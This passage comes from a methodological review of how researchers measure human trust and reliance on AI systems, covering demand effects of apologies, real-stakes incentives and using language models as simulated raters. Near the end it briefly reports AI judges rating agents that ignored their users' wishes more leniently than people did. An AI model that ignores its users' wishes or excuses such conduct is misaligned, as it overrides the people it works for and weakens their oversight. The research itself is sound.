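For research on recovery, it is more useful to know whether trust and reliance rise and fall together. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, the automation became more reliable during the experiment for one group and less reliable for another. People's dependence on it followed the change in both groups, but their trust ratings stayed the same, so a researcher with only the questionnaire would have concluded that people hadn't noticed the change.

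Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) reviewed six studies in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* and concluded that falls in reported trust don't consistently bring matching falls in reliance. That is plausible, but only one of the six studies deliberately exposed people to AI errors, so the evidence that this happens after an error comes mainly from a single experiment.

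People also rely on AI for reasons unrelated to trust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because approaching an expert involved social barriers, which an apology from the AI wouldn't remove.

A closer test of the link compares each rating with the person's next decision. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) examines whether trust after one problem predicts switching on the next. The order matters because behaviour can also affect ratings. In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) analysed an experiment in which a robot scouted buildings and advised people whether to wear protective gear. The robot's advice followed a script, so differences in how well people did came from their own choices.

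Participants who made more correct choices rated the robot as more benevolent and as having more integrity. After controlling for the version of the robot and how often participants followed it, Gurney and colleagues estimated that someone who made 20 correct choices out of 24 would rate its benevolence about 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale than someone who made 15. The outcome may not have caused all of this difference, because careful people may both choose well and give higher ratings. Researchers can keep the outcome from influencing a rating by collecting the rating before participants learn the outcome, as the drone study did with its final rating.

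### From vignettes to real stakes

People reading a vignette have no AI to use, so they can only say whether they would rely on it, and their answer has no consequences for them. With a working system, participants can delegate a task, see it go wrong and take it back, so researchers can measure trust recovery in behaviour as well as in ratings. None of the experiments here presented the same failure both ways, so any estimate of how well vignette results carry over to real use is largely a guess. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people either to read about the language-class assistant or to use it with their own calendar for a week.

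Paying people for correct decisions gives them something to lose, but it also changes what their reliance on the AI means, because someone who earns a bonus for accuracy should follow an accurate AI even if they dislike its values. Researchers can't use this kind of payment when there is no correct answer, as in triage.

Real consequences are a better incentive for decisions about values. Park and colleagues asked people which adviser they would allow to divide an imaginary $1,000 among charities. If the researchers had donated even $10 as the chosen adviser directed, participants who delegated would have risked giving money to a cause they opposed.

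### When participants guess the hypothesis

If a robot makes a mistake, apologises and displays a sad face before participants rate their trust in it, most of them can guess what result the researchers are hoping for. Some will give a higher rating to help, and a few may give a lower one to resist.

A comparison group that gets no apology doesn't solve this problem, because only the people who heard the apology received the hint. The repair effect therefore includes both the trust the apology restored and any wish on the participants' part to be helpful. The same applies to a message saying that the AI has been updated.

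Researchers can make it harder for participants to guess the expected answer by putting several ordinary trials between the apology and the trust question, or by asking about trust among other topics. They can also measure how much such guesses affect ratings by telling one random group that they expect the apology to raise trust and another that they expect it to lower trust. If even these blunt hints move ratings by only 0.1 points, guessing can't explain much of a 0.5-point repair effect, but if they move ratings by 0.6 points, it could explain all of it. Measuring trust with a choice that involves real money also helps, since few people will give up money to please a researcher.

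### Replacing participants with language models

If AI answers are hard to tell from human ones, researchers might be tempted to use them deliberately. A language model can rate hundreds of scenarios overnight without fatigue, which would help with this field's shortage of scenarios. It could also find confusing questions before people see them.

The main objection to using a model's trust ratings is that the model has no experience to report. Tchernichovski and Jacoby observe in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (2026) that an AI can write fluently about a shampoo it has never used. Similarly, a model that reads about an assistant's failure has not lost anything because of it, so its trust rating is only a prediction of what people would say.

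Such predictions can be too consistent. Westwood's agent took on many different identities to answer a questionnaire about enjoying thinking, and its answers had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.99. Anyone who tested a new trust scale this way would probably conclude that it was nearly perfect. On another questionnaire, the agent never endorsed two of the items, probably because of its safety training. Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI answers resembled one another more than human answers did, although each covered more themes. A simulated sample may therefore understate how much people differ, making a study's margins of error too small.

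*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, a guide to using models to rate words, warns against relying on the models without enough validation. It adds that companies change or withdraw commercial models, so other researchers may be unable to reproduce the ratings.

A reasonable compromise is to have people rate some of the scenarios and use their answers to correct the model's:

corrected average = model's average for all scenarios + (people's average − model's average for the shared scenarios)

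Suppose a model rates 40 scenarios and its ratings average 4.2. People rate a random eight of them, and their ratings average 3.6, while the model's ratings for the same eight average 4.3. The model's average is 0.7 too high on those eight, so the corrected average for all 40 is 4.2 − 0.7 = 3.5. This estimate is more precise than the human average alone only if the model's ratings rise and fall with people's across scenarios.

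Researchers also have to make the correction separately for each condition. In the study by Oh and colleagues, the AI judges seemed more tolerant than people were of agents that ignored their users' wishes. If a model overrates a misaligned agent by 1 point and an aligned one by 0.2, subtracting the same amount from both ratings would leave the difference between them 0.8 points too small.
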